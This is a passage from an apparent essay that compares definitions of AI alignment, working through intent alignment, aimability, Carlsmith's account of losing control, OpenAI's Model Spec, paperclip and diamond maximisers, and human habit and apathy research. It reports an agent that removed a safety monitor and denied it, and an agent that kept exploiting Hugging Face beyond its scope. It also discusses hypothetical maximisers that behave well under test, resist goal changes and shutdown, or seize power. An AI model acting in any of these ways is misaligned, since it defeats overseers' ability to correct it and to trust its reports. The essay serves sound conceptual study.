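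*Position* (2024), a review of alignment research, lists two difficulties with choosing values as the target: specifying the values and deciding who selects them. One kind of proposal uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. Another looks for principles on which different people's views would ideally converge. Both are difficult, because majority voting can produce circular preferences, as it did for the company board, and people's views might never converge.

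*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects on more practical grounds that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to use. It proposes that values are criteria people use to make choices and don't treat as merely instrumental. For instance, a doctor's preference for one drug over another depends on which drugs exist, while honesty with patients may guide her choices for its own sake. Researchers can ask people which criteria they applied to particular choices and check a model against their answers.

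### Whose goals

The man's wife appears only in the last row of the table. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) centres on this difference. A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever harm it does to others. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

In one of their examples, Ted wants his program for screening job applicants to be free of racial bias, so he removes race from the training data. The program's decisions are still biased because it uses names, addresses and schools that are correlated with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation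 but leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Economists have long studied how an employer can get an employee to act in the employer's interest without constant supervision. They usually assume that the employee already has different goals, and they look for incentives such as bonuses. Korinek and Balwit point out that an AI's operator also has to give the system its goals. This can go wrong if the operator doesn't know what they want or fails to convey it, or if the system fails to turn the goal into the right actions. Ted knew he wanted fair decisions but failed to convey this, because deleting a column of data is a poor way to specify fairness.

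Better engineering might fix Ted's program, but it won't help with Mark's, because Mark doesn't want to change it. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to laws, markets and social norms. They don't expect anyone to work out a complete ranking of outcomes for society, but a partial one may be enough, since people can agree that a social network shouldn't incite violence even if they disagree about how much politics it should show.

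Premise 2 is very close to direct alignment. The main difference is that it refers to a system's makers, while Korinek and Balwit refer to its operator, meaning whoever creates, runs and controls it. They acknowledge that different people could fill these roles. If a company builds a system to sell advertisements and a customer uses it to plan a holiday, the system might be aligned with one of them and not the other.

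### Trying to do what someone wants

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants it to do. This is called *intent alignment*. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. More knowledge would make them a better assistant, but not more aligned by his definition.

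Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned, because A is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

Philosophers distinguish a *de dicto* and a *de re* reading of "A is trying to get what H wants". On the de dicto reading, A's aim is "what H wants", under that description, whatever it turns out to be. On the de re reading, H wants a particular thing, in this case oranges, and A is trying to get that thing. The assistant with the apples passes on the de dicto reading, which is the one Christiano intends, and fails on the de re reading. An assistant that cared only about oranges would fail on the de dicto reading but pass on the de re reading for as long as H wanted oranges. If H stopped wanting them, it would keep buying them.

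You can't always tell from behaviour which kind of assistant you have. If H does like apples, an assistant that wants what H wants will fill the same basket as one that just wants apples. The way to separate them is to change the circumstances, as with the mouse on ice. Tell both assistants that H now prefers oranges, and only the one that wants what H wants has a reason to switch. (The other might switch too, if it thought H would otherwise replace it, so the test works better on assistants that aren't very cunning.)

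Unlike Yudkowsky's definition, intent alignment requires a system to have goals. A system that isn't trying to do anything can't be trying to do what H wants. An oracle with no goals therefore isn't intent-aligned, however safe and useful it is, though it isn't working against H either.

Christiano admits the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for a neural network, and its training objective doesn't determine what it is trying to do, any more than natural selection determines what people are trying to do. He thinks "what H wants" is even harder to define.

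### The argument over the word

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often debated these questions with Christiano, objected that MIRI had already been using "alignment" in the wider, outcome-based sense, so if Christiano said that a method could achieve alignment, many people would think it solved far more than he meant.

Dai also worried about what the narrow definition leaves out. An AI that sincerely wants to help people might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement can't keep up. It might also produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Under Christiano's definition, these are failures of competence, and Dai thought this made them sound less urgent than they are.

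Christiano replied that the wide definition covers almost everything that bears on human survival. Progress in fundamental physics would become part of alignment, for example, because an advanced AI might accidentally blow up the world in a physics experiment. He added that an AI may well settle whether P equals NP, but that doesn't make the question an alignment problem. He also thought that nearly all of MIRI's own research fitted his narrower definition. Shah supported him, arguing that separating motivation from competence isolates the most urgent problem. He reasoned that an AI that is trying to do what people want will make mistakes, but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

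Dai's hardest question was where honest mistakes end and misalignment begins. He imagined an AI that infers what its user wants and generally does it well, but fails to realise that the user would object to running simulations of suffering minds. Christiano called this a moral error by an aligned AI. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is misaligned, and its secrecy shows it knows people don't want this. Dai thought that if an error were large enough, nobody would still say the AI was trying to do what its user wanted. Christiano had no formal way to draw the line, but pointed out that nobody had offered a convincing one for any other realistic definition of alignment.

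Another participant proposed an intermediate standard under which an aligned system should fail gracefully, so that a developer's moral mistake, judged by the developer's own values, doesn't automatically cause a catastrophe. The participant added that a stronger definition would be needed if developers might sincerely want to destroy the world, because aligning a system with such developers would be too trivial an achievement.

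Christiano later conceded that he shouldn't have used a definition to suggest which problems matter most. Most of what remained was a disagreement about a word, and Dai has a good case about how people understand it. In later informal Twitter polls, people split fairly evenly between taking "alignment" to mean making AI good and taking it to mean making AI do what its makers intend. But Christiano's definition has an advantage for examining a particular system, because you can ask what the system is trying to do now, while whether running it leads to good outcomes also depends on wars, elections and physics.

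### Aiming at anything at all

*Aimability* is the possibility of making an AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, whether good or bad. Some people want to use this word for most of what researchers now call alignment, and to call the choice of good goals *goalcraft*. They compare using one word for both to having one name for designing car engines and programming satellite navigation. They also fear that a problem without a name will attract few researchers, which would leave the choice of goals to whoever is least scrupulous. Their main example of goalcraft is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that an AI should pursue roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

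Aimability is compatible with any goal, but it requires more than effort. An assistant that tries to buy what its user wants but keeps bringing back the wrong fruit is intent-aligned but badly aimed.

Soares thinks that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition "at anything at all", rather than working out what to point it at. He expects the first AI minds to be a mess of improvised parts, with no distinct slot where people could put a goal. What such a mind ends up doing would depend on how it reflects on itself and settles its internal conflicts. To build a mind with something like a goal slot that stays the same through this process, people would have to understand cognition much better than he expects them to. He poses this problem with an imagined machine that maximises diamonds, and finds that people respond with ways to make an AI care a little about diamonds in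 some situations.

He also believes that a full superintelligence will have resolved most of its internal conflicts and will behave as if it had a particular goal, but that by then it won't let anyone change it. One reader asked why, given that humans remain unsure about their goals. A defender of Soares replied with the example of an AI that sets out to make lots of watery stuff, then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form, deuterium. Part of the AI might favour one kind of water and part the other, so that it keeps undoing its own work. Or it might conclude that it likes only heavy water, or decide to make 90% heavy and 10% ordinary. The defender expected capable AIs to stop working against themselves, but not necessarily to settle on a single kind of water.

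This is Grace's pressure towards consistency again, and it has the same limits because it starts from a system that already has goals. The example also adds a problem for aiming an AI at a goal. Makers who told the AI to produce water might never have thought about deuterium, and then there would be no fact about which kind of water they had intended.

Current models have shifting preferences, which fits the first part of Soares's description quite well. But they also pursue assigned goals competently, so people can evidently get a messy system to pursue a task, most of the time, without finding or building a goal slot. It is much less clear whether a system that could reflect on its goals and change itself would keep pursuing the goals it was assigned.

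### Solving the problem without shared values

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent agents, avoided losing control to them, and become able to get the agents' main benefits safely. He deliberately leaves the agents' motives open. A superintelligence might care about something peculiar and still design good medicines when asked, because it has scruples about deceiving people or has no promising way to seize power.

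Carlsmith contrasts this with *complete alignment*, in which AIs fully share the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection. The demand for complete alignment comes from assuming that nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, and that it pursues its long-term goals without limit. Goals that are slightly wrong could then ruin the whole future. Carlsmith doesn't make these assumptions, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them. He thinks people can probably restrict what an AI is able to do, give it something like a rule against lying, and keep the power to shut it down, in which case its goals needn't be perfect.

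People who never build superintelligent agents have, in his terms, *avoided* the problem. This can still be a success if they get the benefits in some other way, perhaps through Scientist AI. People who build such agents but can safely use them only for, say, mathematics have *handled* it.

In Carlsmith's account of losing control, an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. An AI general that conquers a neighbouring country on a dictator's orders hasn't gone rogue, but it would if it then refused to give back command of the army. So his standard of safety, like direct alignment, is compatible with terrible results for everyone else.

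It can also be hard to say what people intended for a case they never considered. Carlsmith imagines an AI company whose written rules happen to imply that its AI should lie about its own safety when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, a case the writers never thought about. He thinks the worst cases are easier, because if the rules turned out to imply killing everyone, the writers would plainly have said no if asked.

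### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI faces this problem with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as "the foundation of this approach".

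The intent belongs to several parties. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how a "chain of command" settles conflicts. If a user asks for help making a bomb, OpenAI's safety rules override the request. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, the request generally overrides the rule against abuse, which is only a default.

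OpenAI explicitly rejects moral values as the main target. The March article says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models "to pursue autonomously". If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. So a model should help a user write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification.

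In the October version, OpenAI also warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, and equally against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Suppose a user wants to send an angry email and would probably regret it. The model can raise this, but it shouldn't act as though the user had already changed their mind. In Gabriel's terms, the model should follow the user's intentions and can mention their informed preferences. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, likes much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. He also contrasts its rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

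Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The March article gives several general reasons why models depart from the Spec. One is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. In Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximiser story, the paperclips result from the same kind of failure.

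## Whether a paperclip maximiser can be aligned

People who disagree about whether a paperclip maximiser could be aligned often have different machines in mind. Three maximisers and two other systems cover most of the cases:

- The *accidental maximiser* acquired its goal in training while its makers were aiming at something else.
- The *factory maximiser* has an owner who told it to make as many paperclips as possible, and meant as many as the factory could sell.
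- The *commissioned maximiser* has an owner who wants paperclips above all else. She knows that it will turn everything into paperclips, herself included, and orders it anyway.
- The *obedient assistant* tries to do what its operator wants, which may or may not involve paperclips.
- The *predictor* answers questions and has no goal.

The table applies four possible tests of alignment to each of them, assuming that the maximisers are far more capable than people.

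| System | Has a stable goal | Pursues the goal specified | Tries to do what its operator wants | Running it turns out well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental maximiser | Yes | No | No | No |
| Factory maximiser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Commissioned maximiser | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reading | No |
| Obedient assistant | Not necessarily | Usually | Yes | Depends on the operator |
| Predictor | No | No | No | Depends on how people use it |

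Having a stable goal is a limiting case of alignment, in which the target is so loose that any goal will do.

Premise 2 counts a system as aligned if it pursues the goal its makers *meant* it to have. That is usually the goal they specified, but the factory owner specified one goal and meant another. Premise 2 therefore makes the factory maximiser misaligned and the commissioned maximiser aligned.

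### How the verdicts come out

The accidental maximiser has a stable goal that nobody specified or wants. Training has already produced small examples of unintended goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to pursue the keys as well as the chests. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that clearer instructions don't always prevent this.

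The factory maximiser pursues the goal in its instructions, even though it may know that its owner wanted something else, because understanding an intention is different from adopting it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of the agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but concluded that they should continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same.

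People can too easily call any bad result unintended after the event. Großmann argues that we should fix the intention in advance, because otherwise almost any harm can count as evidence of misalignment. The factory owner meets this requirement because he meant "as many as we can sell" before he switched the machine on. But suppose the machine had made exactly that many and put his brother's paperclip firm out of business. He might say he never intended this, although he had never considered it beforehand.

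The commissioned maximiser pursues a goal that its owner specified and meant. Whether it tries to do what she wants depends on whether "what she wants" is read *de re* or *de dicto*. She wants paperclips and it tries to make them, so it passes on the de re reading. It fails on the de dicto reading, which Christiano intended for intent alignment, because its aim isn't "whatever she wants". If she came to prefer staples, it would go on making paperclips. So even someone who judges alignment only by the operator's wishes, regardless of harm to others, can deny that this machine is aligned.

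The obedient assistant may have a permanent goal of doing what its operator wants, or only a new assigned goal for each task. It usually pursues the goal as stated, but departs from the wording when that misstates what the operator wants. If the factory owner told it to make as many paperclips as possible, it would make as many as he could sell. The outcome depends on who gives the orders. If the operator were the woman who wants paperclips above all, the assistant would be about as deadly as the maximiser, at least until she changed her mind.

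The predictor fails the first three tests because it has no goal, but unlike the accidental maximiser it isn't working against anybody.

The verdicts on outcomes are about what one should expect to happen. A power cut might stop the accidental maximiser in its first hour and prevent any harm, but this would be luck. Großmann compares this to the law of negligence, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. It does what people then wanted and could foresee. If Transformers later contributed to some disaster, a test based purely on consequences would make the system misaligned decades after it had done its work.

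There may be an exception to the pessimistic verdicts on maximisers. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, describes a suggestion by the philosopher Will MacAskill that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser might turn out fine if it disliked risk and kept its promises. (Bensinger isn't sure how seriously MacAskill meant this.) People could then make a deal with it. Suppose they offer it $10^{20}$ paperclips to cooperate. If it rebels, it has a 10% chance of getting $10^{30}$ and otherwise ends up with one. A machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips will rebel, because

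$$0.1\times10^{30}=10^{29}$$

which is a billion times what the deal offers. Now suppose that the machine's utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips, to base 10. The deal is worth 20 and rebelling is worth only $0.1\times30=3$, so the machine accepts.

But this cautious machine isn't a paperclip maximiser by Yudkowsky's definition, because it turns down the larger expected number of paperclips. It is safer because its goal is slightly different. People would also have to know that it was cautious and honest before relying on the deal. According to Bensinger, when faced with the worry that such deals might not work, MacAskill answered that people should make sure they do. Bensinger thinks a more natural answer would be not to build a misaligned superintelligence.

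### From some goal to the goal we choose

The commissioned maximiser raises the question of whether anyone could build it. Even if every AGI has some goal, it doesn't follow that we can give an AGI the goal we choose, though people sometimes make this inference. In the same way, everybody may have a favourite song without a record company being able to choose it for them.

It helps to write $H(a,g)$ for "the AGI $a$ has the goal $g$". Premise 1 is then

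$$\forall a\;\exists g\;H(a,g)$$

or "for every AGI, there is some goal that it has". The orthogonality thesis is roughly

$$\forall g\;\exists a\;H(a,g)$$

or "for every goal, there is some possible AGI that has it". The order makes a difference. If every possible AGI cared only about its own survival, premise 1 would be true and the orthogonality thesis false. If the possible AGIs included one for every goal and a few with no goal, the thesis would be true and premise 1 false.

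Neither formula mentions anyone building anything. To order a paperclip maximiser, people need a method $m$ that they can actually use, and that turns a chosen goal into an AGI with that goal:

$$\exists m\;\forall g\;H(m(g),g)$$

The orthogonality thesis makes building an aligned machine less hopeless, because it implies that such a machine is possible. But it does not explain how to build one.

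Yudkowsky notes that the orthogonality thesis isn't meant to hold for every kind of agent. AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's theoretical agent with limits on its computation, can only have goals about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to alter it to have a goal about the amount of diamond in the world. Bostrom says that we could predict a superintelligence's behaviour from its designers' wishes if we could suppose that they were able to engineer its goals successfully. The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that designers would be able to do this.

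In a 2022 online discussion, a critic of Yudkowsky argued for the same conclusion in a different way. Pessimists think that almost any AGI would kill everyone as a means to its ends. The critic suggested that it should therefore be easy to give an AGI the goal of killing everyone, which would show that people can choose its goals. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the pessimists' argument is about instrumental goals, which an AGI would adopt whatever its final goal was. Someone stranded on an island will look for a boat no matter where they want to go, and you can predict this without being able to choose their destination.

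Without a method, people could perhaps build one AGI after another until one had the right goal. They would have to survive the failures, and they would need a way to recognise the right goal even though a machine with a different one would have a reason to behave well during the tests. If they succeeded by luck, premise 2 would still count the machine as aligned, because it would pursue the goal its makers intended. People who care about aimability would not be satisfied, because the makers couldn't have relied on getting that result.

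Whether a reliable alignment method exists is an engineering question. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* observes that, so far, few concrete proposals for aligning superintelligent systems are free of known catastrophic flaws.

### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* isolates the problem of choosing a machine's goal. The task is to describe a program that would make about as much diamond as is physically possible. The program may run on an unrealistically large but finite computer, and the goal is meant to be as precise as possible, so neither slow hardware nor the vagueness of human values could explain a failure.

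A carbon atom, for this purpose, is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. It counts as diamond while it has bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. If $\tau_i$ is the time that carbon atom $i$ spends in this state, measured along the atom's own path through space and time, the machine should maximise

$$U=\sum_i\tau_i$$

This has the same form as Yudkowsky's formula for paperclips. The remark about neutrons settles a question that the makers of the imaginary water machine left open because they never thought about deuterium. A diamond machine that discovered heavier isotopes of carbon would not have to work out whether they count, because its makers have already said that they all do.

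A precise goal removes some familiar difficulties. The makers don't have to explain fairness or happiness to a computer. If their definition is right, nothing that scores highly will turn out to be something they wouldn't call diamond. But several problems remain:

- *Ontology identification* is the problem of connecting the goal to the machine's picture of the world when nobody knows in advance what that picture will look like. The goal mentions carbon atoms. The machine may learn to describe the world in terms of fields, or in terms that no physicist has thought of, and nothing in its description need carry the label "carbon".
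- The machine can alter itself and build other machines. Its goal has to survive these changes, and the machines it builds have to make diamonds too.
- It has to understand that it is part of the physical world. Otherwise it might see no objection to dropping an anvil on its own computer.
- Other agents may be able to predict what it will do, so it needs a good theory of how to choose when its choices affect their predictions.

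Arbital also describes an easier version, in which the computer is outside the world it acts on and nobody can predict its choices. Ontology identification then seems to be the main remaining difficulty, but even this version is unsolved.

An engineer in a forum discussion asked why anyone would try to make diamonds this way instead of giving an AI a series of small jobs, such as planning a factory's layout, ordering the equipment and taking the finished stones out of a particular machine. A defender of MIRI's approach largely agreed. Sensible developers would divide up the work like this and use the weakest AI that could do each part. The purpose of the diamond problem is to find out whether people understand how to direct a mind at anything, so solving it would be useful even if nobody built the machine.

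### The case for calling it a success

Deliberately building a paperclip maximiser would require much the same understanding as building a diamond maximiser. In the 2022 discussion, the defender of Yudkowsky said that if people could build an AGI and know in advance that it would maximise paperclips and nothing else, they would probably have "solved most of the alignment problem". Getting from there to saving the world need not be a huge leap.

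This claim depends mainly on the phrases "know in advance" and "nothing else". Plenty of training methods might produce a machine with some preference for paperclips. The achievement would be knowing that paperclips were its only final goal, and would remain so after it had learned new physics and rewritten its own code. Anyone who could do that would have overcome the failure that produces the accidental maximiser, which would be an important advance even if its first use were harmful.

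The weak point is the phrase "any molecule", because a method that works for paperclips might not work for a better goal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like making paperclips than one with human-like values. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, goes further and criticises the assumption that the technical problem of giving an AI its goals is wholly separate from the choice of goals. A goal that is easy to specify with one training method may be very unnatural with another, although a fully general method may still be found.

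A method that depends on exact physical definitions might work for diamonds but be useless for kindness, which has none. A method that draws on what a language model has learned from human writing might do better with kindness than with a goal defined by how long carbon atoms spend in a particular state. Success with paperclips would therefore be much more significant if it came from a general method than if it depended on something peculiar to paperclips. One reader of the Arbital page, however, doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people care about.

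### Whether an AGI can have a final goal at all

*GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, a post about OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, argues with low confidence that people probably won't be able to give an AGI a final goal. It considers two ways people might build an AGI.

People trying to build a paperclip maximiser might extend a system like AlphaGo, which learns by getting better at a single goal. In Go, every stone on the board affects who wins, so training can show which changes to the system are improvements. But most things in the natural world have almost nothing to do with paperclips. A system that learned only from its success at making them might never form the concept of a dog, for example, or understand the world well enough to be generally intelligent.

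Or they might train a system to model the world without any particular task, much as GPT-3 learned to predict the next word in a text. This produces broad understanding but no obvious way to add a goal. Before training, the system has no concept of a paperclip for the goal to refer to. After training, it may have the concept somewhere among its billions of parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion), but its makers don't know how the parameters work together. The post concludes that the makers could only apply "pressures", like the pressures people feel to eat and drink, which usually influence behaviour but don't guarantee it.

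Developers have since combined the two approaches by training a model first to predict text and then to follow instructions, so it already knows what a paperclip is when they start to shape its aims. A paperclip maximiser that already understood the world would not need a separate interest in dogs, because it would study them whenever it expected the knowledge to lead to more paperclips. Current models pursue assigned goals competently, so the post underestimates what pressures can achieve.

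The post's doubts about final goals have held up better, since experiments on current models haven't found any. If the post is right, nobody can build the commissioned maximiser, and for the same reason nobody can build a machine with the permanent final goal of benefiting humanity.

### Objections to the broad sense

Premise 2 uses "aligned" in a broad sense that allows any goal the makers intended. An obvious objection is that an AI aligned in this sense need not be safe. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) identifies three ideals that researchers pursue under the name of alignment. *Task reliability* requires an AI to do what people want, judged by its developers' intentions. *Social judiciousness* requires it not to create or worsen undesirable trends in society. *Takeover avoidance* requires it not to optimise for undesirable effects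 in the world.

The commissioned maximiser does very well on task reliability and as badly as possible on the other two ideals. The ideals can also conflict in ordinary research. A model that makes things up less often is more reliable and may reduce the spread of misinformation. But it is also more competent, which is a drawback for anyone who fears that a competent model with bad aims will deceive its overseers.

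Defenders of the broad sense can reply that different failures need different remedies, as with Ted's screening program and Mark's social network. Better engineering could prevent an accidental maximiser, but it would only make a commissioned one easier to build. Calling both "misaligned" would hide this difference. A commenter on Grietzer's essay accepts that a bad person could cause extinction with an AI that reliably does what its user specifies, and concludes that society should make sure no one can choose a superintelligence's goal alone.

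The rival senses don't correspond very closely to safety either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes a definition by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales under which goals are misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. By that definition, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and so would a machine that was about to dismantle the planet.

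Some people worry that being able to aim an AI is the danger. One participant in a forum discussion argued that an AI nobody can aim will have goals that drift at random, so it will cause only short-term trouble and never take over the world. On this view, research on aiming brings the dangerous moment closer. Another participant replied that an AI might come to want something specific, and become much more capable as a result, even if nobody could choose what it wanted. The accidental maximiser is an AI of this kind. Leaving AI unaimable is therefore no protection, but it is still reasonable to worry about what people like the woman who ordered the commissioned maximiser would do with an AI they could aim.

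A different objection applies to the limiting case, in which any stable goal is enough for alignment. All three maximisers pass, including the one whose goal nobody wanted, and so does every other optimiser with a settled criterion. If "goal" has its weak sense, rocks pass too. The test also gives the system no target outside itself to match. The accidental maximiser could be called aligned with its own goal, but so could every system with a goal, and the word "misaligned" would have no use.

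There is no good defence of the test against this objection. The objection doesn't apply to premise 2, because a machine can fail to do what its makers intended. It also explains how premise 1 can seem to support the conclusion about paperclips. If having a goal were enough for alignment, showing that every AGI has a goal would show that every AGI is aligned.

### When the owner changes her mind

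A paperclip maximiser may also kill the person who commissioned it, because it can use the atoms in her body and she might try to switch it off. It seems perverse to call a machine aligned with someone it is about to kill.

One reply is that she knew this and wanted the paperclips anyway. People sometimes choose to die for a cause, and a machine that helps them isn't acting against their wishes. If her only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, she has already accepted her own death.

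The reply works only as long as she feels the same way. Suppose she sees a child in the next town after the machine has finished with it, and decides that paperclips aren't worth it. The machine has a reason to resist any change to its goal, so it carries on. It still pursues the goal she meant it to have when she built it, so it is still aligned by premise 2. But although nothing in the machine has changed, it no longer does anything she wants, even on the de re reading.

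Premise 2 therefore needs a date. If the makers' original intention is what counts, they can be at the mercy of an aligned machine. If their present intention counts, a machine with a fixed final goal can stay aligned only while they don't change their minds. An obedient assistant would have stopped when she did. (For that very reason, she might have preferred the maximiser at the start. Someone who cares about paperclips above all has a motive to protect them from her own second thoughts.)

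Makers who gave a machine a more sensible final goal, such as realising their present idea of a good society, would have the same problem if they later found a mistake in that idea.

### Alignment without a goal

Premise 2 isn't useful for a system with no goal, such as the predictor, and existing definitions give strangely different results. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* quotes Dung's account, under which a model is aligned if its goals, its values or the objective function it optimises correspond to what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise. A predictor with no goals or values would count as misaligned, unless we say it optimises its training objective. The same paper quotes Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour caused by problems with a system's objectives. On that definition, a system with no objectives can't behave in a misaligned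 way, however bad its predictions are.

A commenter on Grietzer's essay thinks the question contains a "type error". An axe helps its owner cut down trees, but it doesn't intend to, so it makes no sense to call it aligned with the owner's goals. The commenter would say the same of language models, but this is harder to accept now that they pursue assigned goals. It is a reasonable way to talk about the predictor, which has no goals at all, so it would be odd to praise it for having no unintended ones.

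Many researchers avoid the difficulty by defining alignment in terms of behaviour. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a common definition that also covers an AI's goals and values. But it says that research in practice concentrates on behaviour, and aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. The predictor can pass or fail this test. If its makers meant it to give honest probabilities, it passes in that respect when events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and fails when it shades its answers to please the person asking.

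This definition is useful for current systems, but it doesn't distinguish a system that will keep behaving as intended from an accidental maximiser that does so only while waiting for a better opportunity. Predicting what a system will do when that opportunity comes requires asking about its goals, if it has any.

They also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Grietzer expects many influential AI systems to be composites of several AI and non-AI parts. Suppose the woman who loves paperclips can't buy a maximiser so, like the hurried officials who wanted a vaccine, she connects the predictor to a short program that acts on its answers. The composite pursues the goal she chose, so by premise 2 it is an aligned paperclip maximiser, although the predictor still has no goal.

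## What human intelligence shows

The woman who connected a predictor to a short program made an agent from one part that knew a great deal and another that supplied a goal. In people, knowledge and goals come together. If people could not lose their goals without also losing their intelligence, that would give premise 1 some support. Evidence on this comes from the many things people do out of habit, and from brain injuries that remove most of a person's initiative but leave much of their reasoning intact.

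### Goals and habits

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pursuing food, or it may only have a *habit*, a response that its surroundings trigger directly, regardless of what the response leads to. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains the *outcome-devaluation test*, which Adams and Dickinson developed to tell the difference. A rat first learns to press the lever. The experimenters then spoil the reward, either by letting the rat eat pellets until it is full or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new. If the rat was pressing because it wanted pellets, it should now press less.

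After moderate training, rats press a lever less once they no longer want the food it delivers, but after long training they keep pressing. So an action can begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit, and someone watching the rats while they still wanted the food could not tell the two apart.

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found the same change in people. They trained 31 participants, for either one day or three, to press keys for two kinds of snack. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing keys for that snack.

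De Wit and her colleagues tried five times to show that longer training makes people's behaviour more habitual, and failed every time. In the first of the experiments described here, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by an average of 74 percentage points, while responses to the other wrist's signal fell by 2, and the extra practice made no significant difference. A second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. The group with a medium amount of practice showed a hint of habit, but the group with the most practice did not. The third used imaginary coins, some of which lost their value in a "stock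 market crash", and the last two repeated Tricomi's task.

The evidence that people are more goal-directed than rats is thin. Ninety-six presses of a pedal is very little practice compared with an everyday habit such as locking the front door. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game did produce habits in people, although the keenest players, who got the most practice, were more likely to stay goal-directed. The test can also make goal-directed behaviour look like a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the experimenters don't spoil the reward thoroughly, people may keep working for it because they still want it.

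A second test reverses the effect of the action, so that responding now *prevents* the reward. Kenton and colleagues did something very similar to their imaginary mouse when they made the ice more slippery. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans. Psychologists who can question their subjects and control their training still find it hard to tell whether a person's action serves a goal, so it isn't surprising that this is also hard to tell for a language model.

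Habits show that people can act competently without a goal in the strong sense, at least for a while. This matters less to premise 1 than it might seem, because habits form through repetition in a stable setting, whereas general intelligence includes the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### People who start almost nothing

Somebody who had lost their drive but could still solve unfamiliar problems would be more revealing. A few patients come close. They have *auto-activation deficit* (also called athymhormia or psychic akinesia), usually after damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. They start almost nothing by themselves, but often act normally when somebody prompts them. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (Levy and Dubois, 2006) classes this as one of three kinds of apathy. The other two arise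 from disrupted emotion and disrupted cognition.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and was keen on gardening, reading and fine cooking. Within a few weeks, small strokes left him with, in his words, "no go". He got up and ate only because he thought he ought to. He would sit opposite his neurologist in silence for as long as the neurologist let him, then answer the first question briefly and sensibly. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He stayed this way for the seven years that the neurologists followed him, and he never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

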